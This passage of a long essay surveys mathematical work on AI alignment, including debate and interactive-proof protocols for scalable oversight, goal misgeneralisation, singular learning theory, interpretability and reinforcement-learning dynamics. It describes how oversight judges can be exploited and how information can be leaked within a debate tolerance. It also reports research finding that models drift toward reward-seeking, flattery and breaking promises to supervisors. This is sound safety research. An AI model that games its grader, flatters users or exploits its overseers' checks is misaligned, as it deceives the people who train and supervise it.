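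Some people think such questions can be formalised too. One approach is to treat the right objective as unknown and have the system infer it from what people do, as in the off-switch game. Soares and colleagues object that someone still has to specify what counts as evidence. They imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing dissatisfaction. The system might work out which drugs satisfy people most and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from administering them.

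Another approach, proposed by Gabriel and Keeling, is to formalise a fair procedure and accept whatever principles it produces. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but argues that people then have to define a fair procedure.

Mathematics can help with that more than Großmann's reply suggests. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single voter who switches sides break a tie. People who disagree about majority rule can argue about these three simpler conditions instead. But someone who thinks doctors' votes should count for more on medical answers rejects the first condition, so they can accept May's proof and still reject majority rule.

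## Judging answers the judge could not produce

Arrow's and May's theorems assume that people can say which answer they prefer. Raters can't reliably do this for much of the work that developers want from AI systems. Paying a lawyer to read a thousand-page contract for every training example would be too expensive, and some work is too hard for any available expert to judge. Scalable oversight became a question in complexity theory because researchers in that field had long studied how a weak computer can check the work of a powerful one.

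In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weak verifier of a claim by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a verifier running in polynomial time can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.

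Shamir's method needs the code of the computation, and nobody has the code for human judgement. A verifier can only ask people questions and see their answers, so it has to treat human judgement as a black box. Shamir's theorem is false in general for computations that consult a black box.

### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue for different answers in short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The paper proved that if the judge runs in polynomial time and both debaters play perfectly, debate gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. Any yes-or-no question in PSPACE is equivalent to a statement of the form "there is a move x₁ such that for every reply x₂ there is a move x₃ such that … H(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1", where H is quick to compute. Alice argues for "yes" and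 chooses the odd-numbered moves, Bob argues for "no" and chooses the others, and the judge computes H to decide who wins. The debater arguing for the right answer can win whatever the other does. This argument still works when computing H involves querying a black box.

A judge can settle a dispute about a computation too long to repeat if the two sides first narrow the dispute to a single step. Suppose Alice claims a closing balance for a ledger of one million transactions, and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must then state the balance after 500,000 transactions. If Bob accepts that figure, the dispute moves to the second half of the ledger, and if he rejects it, to the first half. Either way, the remaining stretch starts from a balance they both accept and ends at one they dispute. Each round halves the stretch, and since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 rounds leave a single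 transaction for the judge to check.

If Alice's closing balance was wrong and Bob has been honest, that last stretch starts from a correct balance and ends at an incorrect one, so the judge will find a mistake in it. If Alice has been honest, Bob can only lead the judge to a correct step.

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". Whether debate works with people depends on their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can settle this.

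### Debaters with limited computing power

To win the ledger debate, Bob has to know the correct balance at every midpoint, which is easy for a million additions. But the theorem also covers computations that nobody could carry out. Two debaters could settle how many primes are below 2²⁰⁰ in about 200 rounds, after which the judge tests whether one number is prime. An honest debater would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps to take part, even with the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite.

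*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only slightly more time than the computation takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, writes out every step, the other, Bob, names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a circuit of s logic gates, the judge can decide after reading only log₂ s + 3 bits. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate Bob named and three for the values Alice gave for its output and two inputs.

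People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also treats each human judgement as random. Suppose the debaters are reviewing research on caffeine and learning. Alice rejects a study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that changing the probability of every human answer by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kε, for some constant K. A plan that asks one question and returns the answer has K = 1. A plan that requires 1,000 separate checks to pass can have K as high as 1,000. If each check passes 99.9% of the time instead of always, all 1,000 pass only 37% of the time.

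The number of human judgements grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the computation. Even when K = 1, though, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements with the constants printed in the paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised this theorem in Lean, and they advise readers to trust the constants in that version where the two differ.

A bigger limitation is that Alice has to write out her argument in enough detail for a person to check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer through a short argument that people can't follow, while an argument they could follow is far too long to produce.

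### Flaws that neither side can find

In a recursive debate like the one about the ledger, the debaters expand only the part in dispute, so nobody has to write out the whole argument. But Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* found, in trials with human debaters, that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into sub-questions that neither side can answer, which it called the problem of obfuscated arguments.

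Suppose Alice claims that x is prime, when it is really the product of two huge primes, like the number n in an RSA key. She divides the possible factors into ten equally likely ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. A standard test quickly reveals that x is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. Bob would have to factor x to find out which one. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose. The judge can't rule for Bob whenever he insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, because then he could defeat honest arguments the same way.

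In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) had Bob estimate the probability of each of Alice's sub-claims instead of finding the flaw. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If she names the right direction, she earns more the further off his estimate was. In the prime example, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor, and Alice can't profit because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using a bounded multiple of Alice's computing power, can always find probabilities that she can't exploit on average.

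An honest Alice also needs protection, because Bob could cast serious doubt on her conclusion by casting slight doubt on every sub-claim. The theorem therefore assumes that her argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the majority decides. Overturning that result requires 50 of the 200 to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If Bob gives the conclusion only a 50% chance, he must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points about some study, and Alice can challenge him there. If only 50 of 99 studies favour the drug, a single error reverses the result and ρ = 50.

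Alice's argument about factors is unstable in the same way, since one wrong range ruins it. She could lose with it even if x were prime, and would need a different argument. To stop false arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that true but unstable ones can also lose.

Their bounds are far from practical. The one on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, so a single question about 99 studies gives a factor of 2^297. An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later joined as co-authors. Trying to write the proof in Lean would probably have exposed it sooner.

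*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her sub-claims at random, and the debate moves to that claim. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion. If fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one. With five levels of such arguments, he catches her on average at least once in every 1,024 debates, and about 4,700 debates are enough for a 99% chance of catching her. Checking everything would take 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, judgements.

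In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question and against any opponent, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on such arguments, so extending debate to more delicate arguments means giving up the black-box assumption.

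### Doing without an honest debater

All these protocols assume that one of the two debaters argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and go back to a single prover. Other researchers had proved that using a single prover doesn't work for some computations that consult a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all.

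Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover first commits to a full list of answers, and the verifier then checks 2/ε of them at random. A prover who wants to change the result must falsify more than a fraction ε of the list. With ε = 0.01, the verifier makes 200 checks, and the chance that none of them finds a false answer is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Repeating the protocol lowers this chance.

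That protocol uses cryptography to stop the prover from changing the list later, so its security depends on a hardness assumption. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by rewinding the model, which can't be done to a human witness. The verifier saves the model's state, asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. The model can't fit its second answer to the first question, because it has no memory of that question. The method fails if the model can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't also reset.

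Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Irving and colleagues had used this program as a judge in 2018, when debaters who chose which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. For a computation that consulted the program 2²⁶ times, or about 67 million, the verifier needed about 76 queries and an eighth of the time needed to repeat the computation. It would accept a false result with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. So few queries are enough only if the result would stay the same with roughly 30% of the program's answers wrong, and few human tasks are likely to tolerate that many errors.

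### Debates with real judges

The theorems assume that the judge answers narrow questions correctly, or at least correctly on average. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people and several language models as judges. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and by design about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, and later chose again. In between, some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, possibly the false one.

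| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but a judge who is right 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, falls far short of the judge assumed in the theorems. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but debate didn't help most of the other AI judges either. This matters because developers would probably use AI judges for most training, to save people's time.

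Earlier experiments gave mixed results as well. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates did not help judges in 2022, but debates in 2023 did help when only the debaters could read the relevant text. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate had no consistent advantage when debaters had no such private information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) attributes the 2023 success partly to longer debates and to judges who could ask questions.

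The theorems are about debaters who play well, but Carro and colleagues told their debaters what to argue and didn't train them to win. There is some recent evidence on training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found debate useful for scoring a stronger model's answers with a weak judge. The paper also describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, though all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues cite two further results from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI judge's scores. Wells and colleagues improved a model's mathematical reasoning by training with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

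In the ledger example, suppose the judge is wrong about only one transaction in 10,000, but always about the same ones. A ledger of a million transactions then has about 100 places where a dishonest Alice could hide a false entry. Bob can play perfectly, lead the judge to that entry, and still lose. Carro and colleagues credit Voudouris and colleagues with an argument that diverse juries could reduce this risk. The success of the weighted vote fits that suggestion, though a jury won't help if its members all make the same mistake.

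Some narrow questions may not have an agreed answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is secretly plotting against its developers. Experts could disagree about that no matter how carefully the debaters isolated the question.

A debate can be harmful even if the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines the 2023 protocol, in which Alice reports a probability at each step and loses a challenge only if she is off by more than a set tolerance. She can shade her reports within that tolerance to pass on information about something the judge never asked about, and the amount she reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent bias across several rounds, which limits how much she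 can reveal but gives the judge more work.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute is testing whether outside researchers can solve problems like these. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The fund offers grants of up to £1 million, and its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Its advisory board includes Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs and the standard definition of secure encryption.

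The fund's research agenda, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, includes theoretical and empirical questions. Many concern scalable oversight and debate. The agenda attributes this emphasis to the interests of the institute's teams and their collaborators, not to a view that these topics matter most. Two of the institute's researchers had argued that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it still works with a black box.

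Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols meet that condition for robust computations, as does the faster version that Guan and colleagues released three months later with working code. Both groups acknowledge support from the Alignment Project. Kalai helped found the study of proofs that are efficient for both prover and verifier, so this work is good evidence that a clearly stated problem can draw leading cryptographers into alignment. Li and colleagues solved a comparable problem with money from other funders, so the field doesn't depend on the Alignment Project.

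There is much less evidence that anyone has changed a real system because of these theorems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The closest example may be DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model for mathematical proofs. Li and colleagues compare its training to debate, because one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism.

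Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. A mathematician could start on this without training a model. They could take a finished contract review or literature survey and calculate how few human judgements would have to change to reverse its conclusion. If the answer is usually one or two, spot checks won't be enough, and developers would need to redesign the tasks before they could use these protocols.

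## Predicting what training will produce

Better oversight lets developers score a system's answers more accurately, but many settings of a network's weights would earn the same scores in training and give different answers on other inputs. Levine cites a theorem of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For example, 2,010 weights can memorise random labels for a thousand points in ten dimensions. Classical theorems guarantee good predictions when a model has few weights compared with its data, so they can't explain why large networks predict well on new data, let alone what they will do in unfamiliar situations.

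### An agent that ignores the coin

In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains capable when its inputs change but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In the standard example, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent learned to move right instead of collecting a coin. After they moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level, often passing the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar failure in medicine, where a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

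For a simple enough agent, we can calculate which goal it will learn. Suppose the agent receives two numbers. The first is r in every level, because there is always more of the level to the right. The second is c if the coin is to the right and −c if it is to the left. The agent multiplies these by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and moves right if the total is positive.

In training the coin is always on the right, so the agent always sees (r, c) and the correct move is always right. If the weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (r, c) to them, and they end up as (kr, kc) for some positive k. When somebody puts the coin on the left, the total is

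kr × r − kc × c = k(r² − c²).

The agent therefore runs past the coin if r is larger than c and goes to the coin if c is larger. With r = 2 and c = 1, it learns the wrong goal. If the programmer multiplies the coin signal by 3, it learns the right one, although the task is the same. Random starting weights make no difference in the long run, because k keeps growing while the starting weights stay fixed.

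Levine shows that, in general, the outcome for such linear agents depends on how the inputs are encoded, not on the random start. If even one training level in a thousand has the coin on the left, a linear agent that trains for long enough will go to the coin, since its loss can't approach zero otherwise. Nobody has proved what happens for a network with a nonlinear layer, even if that layer has only two neurons.

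In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features helped drive the agents' behavior. This fits the linear case, where the larger signal dominates, but "salient" is much harder to define for an agent that sees a whole screen of pixels.

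### Measuring how many settings fit

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study which weight settings a learner will favour among those that fit the data well. The idea is that a solution is easier to find when many nearby settings fit almost as well than when every weight must be exactly right.

Take two tiny models whose correct output is always zero. One multiplies its input by a and then by b, so its average squared error is a²b². The other multiplies two independent inputs by a and b respectively and adds the results, so its error is a² + b². In both models, each input has variance 1, and a and b can be anything from −1 to 1.

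The error a²b² is at most 0.0001 when |ab| is at most 0.01. The settings that satisfy this form a cross around the two axes, and integrating shows that the cross covers 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 5.6%, of the square. For a² + b², the settings with error at most 0.0001 form a disc of radius 0.01, which covers only about 0.008% of the square.

| Largest error allowed | Share of settings for a²b² | Share of settings for a² + b² |
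|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 0.008% |
| 0.000001 | 0.79% | 0.00008% |

Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter divides the disc's area by 100 but the cross's by only about 7. The learning coefficient λ measures this rate of shrinkage. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at weights w exceeds the lowest possible loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of settings with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε goes to zero,

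V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where C is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, while the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. If there is a single best setting with a bowl-shaped loss around it, λ is half the number of weights. In a neural network many settings usually compute the same function, which can make λ much smaller.

Watanabe's theorem applies to Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all settings, called the prior, and increases the weight of those that predicted the data well. Its free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the n training examples, averaged over the prior. Under certain conditions,

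Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term,

where Sₙ is the average loss that the true distribution would have had on the same examples. With a million examples, λ log n is 13.8 for the disc. For the cross, the two middle terms come to 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3. If one network contained both kinds of region, the learner would put roughly e^9.5, or about 14,000, times as much weight on the cross, apart from the effect of the bounded term. The expected error on new examples from the same source is also smaller there, since it is approximately λ/n.

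The same reasoning shows how a learner might choose between the coin agent's two goals. Suppose "move right" has a coefficient of 10 and "go to the coin" has one of 100. If both fit the data perfectly, the learner increasingly favours "move right" as the data grows. Now suppose the coin is elsewhere in one training example in 1,000, and that moving right adds 1 to the loss on each of those. After a million examples, "move right" has cost 1,000 in extra loss but saved 90 × 13.8 = 1,243 in complexity, so it still wins. After two million it has cost 2,000 and saved only 1,306, and the learner switches to the coin. (These coefficients are invented, and nobody has calculated them for the real agent.)

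A solution with a smaller coefficient is simpler in one sense, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to be the solution people want, and in this example it is the wrong one.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Developers train language models by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows one path through the possible settings of the weights and may never get near the region with the greatest volume. Watanabe's theorem, as Levine states it, also assumes that some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly and that the loss is a real-analytic function of the weights. Probably no network can reproduce the distribution of human writing exactly. Networks built from the common function max(0, x) violate the second assumption because that function has a corner at zero, but many modern language models use smooth functions instead.

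The best theorems about gradient descent itself cover much simpler networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied networks that only multiply by one matrix after another. If the starting weights are suitably aligned with the data, the learning of each pattern follows its own equation. For two matrices that start in balance it is

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is the strength of the pattern in the data, a is how much of it the network has learned, and τ sets the time scale. This is the logistic equation, so a stays close to zero for a long time and then rises quickly to s. If a starts at 0.001 and τ = 1, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.3 and one of strength 1 at time 3.5. Between those times, the network knows the strong pattern and almost nothing of the weak one. The training error falls in steps, with long flat stretches between them.

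Researchers see similar stages in ordinary networks, and many interpret them as moves between regions with different learning coefficients. To test this, they estimate the local coefficient, λ, around the weights that training has reached. They add random noise to gradient descent, so that the weights move around near the solution, and measure the average rise in loss. At the noise level given by the theory, the total loss over n examples rises by about λ log n. With a million examples, an average rise of 690 would mean that λ is about 50.

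Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in this estimate marked stages in the training of a language model with about three million weights. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other and later learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals and colleagues found that in the much larger Pythia language models, the estimate tracked how far one could compress a model before its predictions got worse. This is good evidence that the estimate measures a real kind of complexity. Levine reports that related methods have since picked out tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a model with a billion weights, though he describes the validation as preliminary.

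These measurements describe the solution that gradient descent reached, but none of them shows that a low coefficient was the reason it reached that solution. To predict a goal, someone would have to compare that solution with others that training could have reached but didn't, and those are much harder to find.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, take a network that has already been trained and try to estimate its average behaviour by calculating with the weights instead of running the network on samples. They want the calculation to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. It might be much more accurate for very rare behaviour, because an event that happens once in a billion runs will probably not appear in a million samples. Developers could then train a network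 to lower the estimated probability of such behaviour, even if nobody has ever seen it.

For example, suppose 100 neurons each receive an independent, normally distributed input z with mean 0 and variance 1, and output max(0, z). Each neuron's output averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so their total averages about 39.9, with a standard deviation of about 5.8. Both figures have exact formulas, so no sampling is needed.

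Suppose the network does something dangerous when the total exceeds 70, which happens about once in 560,000 runs. Assuming the total is normally distributed gives an estimate of about once in 8 million, which is 14 times too low. The real distribution is lopsided because the neurons' outputs are never negative and occasionally large, and accounting for this improves the estimate. Sampling would need about 56 million runs to get within 10% of the real rate.

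In a real network the neurons share inputs, so their outputs are not independent. A better estimate would have to include how each pair of neurons varies together, and perhaps each triple. For 100 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. ARC's researchers assume that quantities are unrelated unless they have found a reason to think otherwise. Finding all the reasons that matter is difficult because training creates relationships between neurons that nobody chose.

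Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested early methods for estimating how often a language model would produce a particular unlikely token, using models with up to four layers. Methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did better than plain sampling, but worse than sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the token.

ARC has since worked on far smaller networks. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One type takes a list of random numbers and is meant to identify the position of the second largest. ARC believed it more or less fully understood a version with 32 weights, which takes three numbers. Despite substantial work, it did not fully understand a version with 432 weights, which takes ten. ARC asked others to find a method that estimates the larger network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling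 does.

Later in the year ARC's researchers had more success with wide networks whose weights are still random. They proved that, if the inputs are normally distributed and the network is wide enough, they could estimate its average output with less computation than sampling needs. But a network with random weights has not learned anything, and ARC could not handle the relationships that training creates even in a network with 432 weights, far fewer than any language model has.

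Such estimates would also be averages over a chosen distribution of inputs, unlike certified bounds, which hold for every input in a set. Someone using the estimates to predict a deployed model's behaviour would have to describe the inputs it will receive, so a rare request that the description omits could still cause harm.

### Finding the concepts inside

Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights would be easier if people knew what its internal quantities meant, and in some small cases they do. Researchers trained a network to add whole numbers modulo p and found that it learned to turn each number into an angle, add the angles, and read off the answer. Somebody who knows this can work out what the network will do with numbers that weren't in its training data. But networks trained on similar tasks from different random starts learn different versions of this method, and researchers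 still find out which ones only after training.

Language models are harder because they seem to use far more concepts than they have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues, a network represents concepts as directions that are only nearly perpendicular. For example, five concepts can share a plane if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring concepts are both active at strength 1, each is read as 1.31. The network can tolerate this error as long as few concepts are active at once.

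Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows how to read such a code exactly. Let x list the strengths of m concepts, at most s of which are active, and suppose the network stores y = Φx in n dimensions. The columns of the matrix Φ are the concepts' directions. If Φ changes the squared length of every vector with at most 2s nonzero entries by less than about 71%, then among all solutions z of Φz = y, x alone has the smallest sum of absolute values, and a computer can find it efficiently. A random Φ almost certainly meets this condition once n is larger than a constant times s log(m/s). For a million concepts with 50 active at a time, s log(m/s) is about 500.

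However, the theorem assumes that Φ is known. Someone who examines a trained network sees only the stored vectors y and has to infer the directions as well. Other theorems cover this case, but they require the active concepts to occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and in real networks many concepts tend to occur together.

Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are always active together with strength 1. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding directions, are trained with a penalty on the total strength of the directions they use. Representing this activity with the two true directions takes a total strength of 2. A single merged direction halfway between them represents the same activity with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty favours the merged direction. If a safety team were looking for "the user asked for this" and "this is harmless",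 and the two nearly always occurred together in its data, it might find a single direction and miss the cases where only one is true.

The superposition hypothesis may also be less important than people thought. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata, who helped draw attention to superposition and now argues that networks mostly don't use it. In his audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds for other models, people may be able to interpret neurons directly, without the recovery theorems. Africa describes Cammarata's claim as a working hypothesis.

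### How habits spread during reinforcement learning

Most of this mathematics concerns learning from fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, any trait that often accompanies high reward can become more common, even if nobody intended to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this effect using the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

The derivation is short. Let π(y) be the probability of output y before an update and π′(y) its probability afterwards, and write w(y) = π′(y)/π(y). Let z(y) be 1 if the output shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The average of w under π is 1, so the change in the trait's frequency is

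E[wz] − E[w]E[z] = Cov(w, z).

This is true of any update, so it can't be used to predict anything without an assumption about how w depends on the reward. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every output by e^(ηr), where r is the output's reward and η is small, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a share p of outputs show the trait and their average reward is Δ higher than that of the other outputs, the trait's frequency rises by about ηp(1 − p)Δ.

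For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user and earn 0.2 more reward on average than the rest, perhaps because they also tend to be more careful. With η = 0.1, one update raises the share of flattering answers by 0.18 percentage points. If the gap in reward stays the same, flattery goes from 1% of answers to half of them in about 230 updates. Starting from one answer in a million, it would take about 690. If flattery never appears, p is zero and it can't spread.

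*Trait Hitchhiking* first tested this on a simple policy that amounts to a table of probabilities. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and the trait was correlated with quality. As expected, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation tracked its frequency very closely. The paper then tested the equation on small language models, which are a harder case because an update that makes one output more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

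Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework leads to the prediction that, with the same total computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even if the user or the developer wants something else.

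The reasoning is easiest to follow in *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a simpler setup. On each task, the model either thinks about how its work will be graded or relies on skills specific to that task. At first, thinking about the grader earns more reward but is very rare. With only one task, the specific skills may improve quickly enough to remove this advantage before thinking about the grader becomes common. With many tasks, every task reinforces that same habit, while practice on one task does little to improve the skills needed for another.

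In this model, reward-seeking wins once the number of different tasks passes a threshold. The threshold follows roughly a power law, so each tenfold reduction in the starting frequency of reward-seeking raises it by about the same factor. A developer who made reward-seeking rarer at the start could therefore lose the benefit by adding more tasks.

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic. Every attempt at a task counts as either reward-seeking or not, a single number describes the tendency to seek reward on each task, and the effects of different tasks simply add up. It also assumes that reward-seeking transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. A commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour good general reasoning for the same reason, and the essay's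 model can't predict which of the two will spread faster without measurements of how well each transfers. The starting point also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which habits that are already common gain the most, so a developer might do better to change the AI before reinforcement learning begins.

### Evidence on reward-seeking

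Højmark and colleagues devised a way to measure reward-seeking in real models. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what its grader and its developer prefer. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and the developer dislikes it. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses that style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the "grader gap" is 60 points. A model that ignored both the grader and the developer would have a gap of about zero.

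They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. A late version's willingness to break a promise to its supervisor also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than an early version's did. In a separate example, a late version answered 4 when asked for a random odd number next to a stray note about a grader that rewards even ones.

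The measurement also gave sensible results on models with known habits. For instance, the gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points after researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its grading.

But the result may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found none. Theories of this kind could explain both results if o3's training was more varied or much longer, or if o3 was already more inclined to think about graders. That flexibility is a weakness until someone measures those quantities. Neither experiment varied the number of tasks while keeping total compute fixed, so neither tests the prediction directly.

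### Whether theory is ahead of experiment

In most of this work, experiments have come before theory. People saw the coin agent fail before anyone could say when a linear agent would fail, and *Physics of RL* set out to explain reward-seeking that researchers had already observed. Gan and colleagues note that about 33 years passed between the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function and the release of ChatGPT. That theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

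The usual reply is that tests cover only the systems and situations that people have tried. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the organisation now puts studying how scheming arises ahead of testing existing models for it, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do."

This is a good argument for making predictions, but they needn't come from theorems. Gan and colleagues describe a formula by Ye and colleagues that relates a language model's loss to the mixture of text it is trained on. Its constants come from small training runs, and it predicts the loss of larger models on untried mixtures. But loss is the wrong quantity for many safety questions, since the coin agent's two goals had the same training loss. To extrapolate a goal or a habit, researchers need to know what to measure. Mathematics has been more useful for this, providing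 the learning coefficient, the covariance between a trait and reward, and the rate at which a habit transfers between tasks.

The accuracy of an extrapolation still depends on its assumptions. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tested one such prediction on a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the penalty is β times the model's divergence from its starting point. If training reaches the best compromise between reward and penalty, the effect of a change in reward should be proportional to 1/β, so halving β should double the effect.

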